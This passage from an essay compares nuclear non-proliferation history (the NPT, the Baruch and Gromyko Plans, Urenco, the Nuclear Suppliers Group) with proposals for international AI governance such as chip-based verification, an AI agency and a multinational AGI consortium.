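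Inspectors can also measure uranium and plutonium, and the amount needed for a bomb changes little. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Large data centres are hard to hide, but counting chips doesn't reveal what the chips are computing, and developers need fewer of them as methods improve. If the number needed halved every year, a safe limit of 10,000 chips would have to fall to 2,500 after two years. A country that steals a trained model can also make as many copies as it likes, whereas stolen uranium is only enough for a certain number of bombs.

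Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Iran's Bushehr power plant runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. A supplier can sell a reactor and its fuel without selling the enrichment plant. The separation isn't complete, because enriching uranium to reactor grade takes more than half the work of reaching weapons grade. But inspectors have no similar measurement for judging whether a general AI model is safe to share.

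The countries involved also differ. In 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop all other countries, including their own allies, from getting nuclear weapons. They limited their own arsenals through separate agreements that set similar limits for both, not by trading technology for restraint. The closest AI equivalent to the treaty would be a deal in which the United States and China stopped other countries from joining the race. Neither superpower accepted second place, so the treaty is no precedent for a deal in which China stops and the United States continues.

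Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies lead AI development. A treaty on AI would have to bind those companies through national laws, which their governments would have to be willing to pass and enforce.

AI develops much faster than nuclear diplomacy moves. Negotiators spent almost three years on the treaty, mostly in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. A delegate told the committee in early 1968 that the latest draft was a clear improvement, but countries still had to approve and ratify it, and it took effect only in 1970. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold in the five years between review conferences. Gavin and colleagues describe the United States as slow to act until a shock. China's first nuclear test in 1964 led to serious work on the treaty, and India's in 1974 led to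 tighter export controls. Waiting for a comparable shock would be dangerous if the first country to build very powerful AI gained a lasting lead.

The treaty's record also suggests that laggards won't accept limits forever if the leaders accept none. Article VI exists because non-nuclear countries demanded it. According to Burr, the United States and Russia had cut their arsenals by about 85% from Cold War levels by 2018. But the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons has now expired. The leader in *The IAEA Solution* continues at full speed and never has to make a promise like the one in Article VI. A real laggard would probably ask for one, and China could press the demand harder than Mexico or Japan could in 1967.

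### The Baruch Plan and other alternatives

Some people think a treaty that leaves dangerous technology in national hands doesn't go far enough. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it proposed a more ambitious arrangement called the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities, from mining uranium to processing it. Countries could have run safer activities under licence. No country could have used a Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would have given up its bombs in stages, once the system was working.

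The Soviet Union answered a few days later with the Gromyko Plan, which would have banned and destroyed nuclear weapons first and kept the veto. Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. If the Soviets had accepted inspections first, the United States could have kept its bombs and learned a lot about Soviet industry. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, the Soviets could have gone on building theirs in secret. Talks failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

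Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several problems, any of which might have been enough to make it fail. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world and already distrusted each other. Some Americans supported international control only cynically, and their government had largely lost hope in it by mid-1946. But the episode suggests that a dangerous technology can turn radical ideas into official policy, at least for a while. They warn against drawing too much from a single case, since one large shock could have changed the outcome.

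In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar plan for AI, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. If it worked, it would end the race, whereas a technology-for-restraint agreement only removes the laggard from it. But it would put great power in one institution. It would also face the same difficulties as the Baruch Plan, because the leader would have to give up its lead and members would have to stop anyone outside from competing.

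Shared ownership can work on a smaller scale. Around 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco, a joint company for enriching uranium. Britain thought cooperating would make it harder for West Germany to divert enriched uranium to weapons, and the United States hoped it would make West Germany more likely to sign the treaty. Friendly countries could run an AI project in the same way. They would no longer race one another, though rivals outside the project could still race them.

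Another option is to deny technology to everyone who might misuse it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's test, coordinates its members' export controls. Denial avoids the risk of helping a weapons programme but, like the American controls on AI chips, does not reward restraint.

### Proposals for an AI agency

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that efforts to build superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules and help make them consistent, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would go beyond both by having inspectors track chips and enforce limits on training.

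Offering chips in exchange for restraint could work better than offering knowledge. A country that relies on foreign chips must keep buying new ones to stay near the frontier, much as Iran's Bushehr reactor relies on Russian fuel. If the country breaks its promise, the supplier can stop deliveries, but it can't take back knowledge it has already shared. This leverage shrinks as countries learn to make advanced chips themselves, which China is working hard to do.

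The United Nations took a much smaller step in August 2025, when its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither can inspect anything. An AI agency could start with assistance, such as helping governments test models and respond to incidents, and add inspections if countries later agreed to limits. It should make its most valuable help conditional on those limits from the start, because nuclear suppliers consistently set such conditions only after India had tested a bomb.
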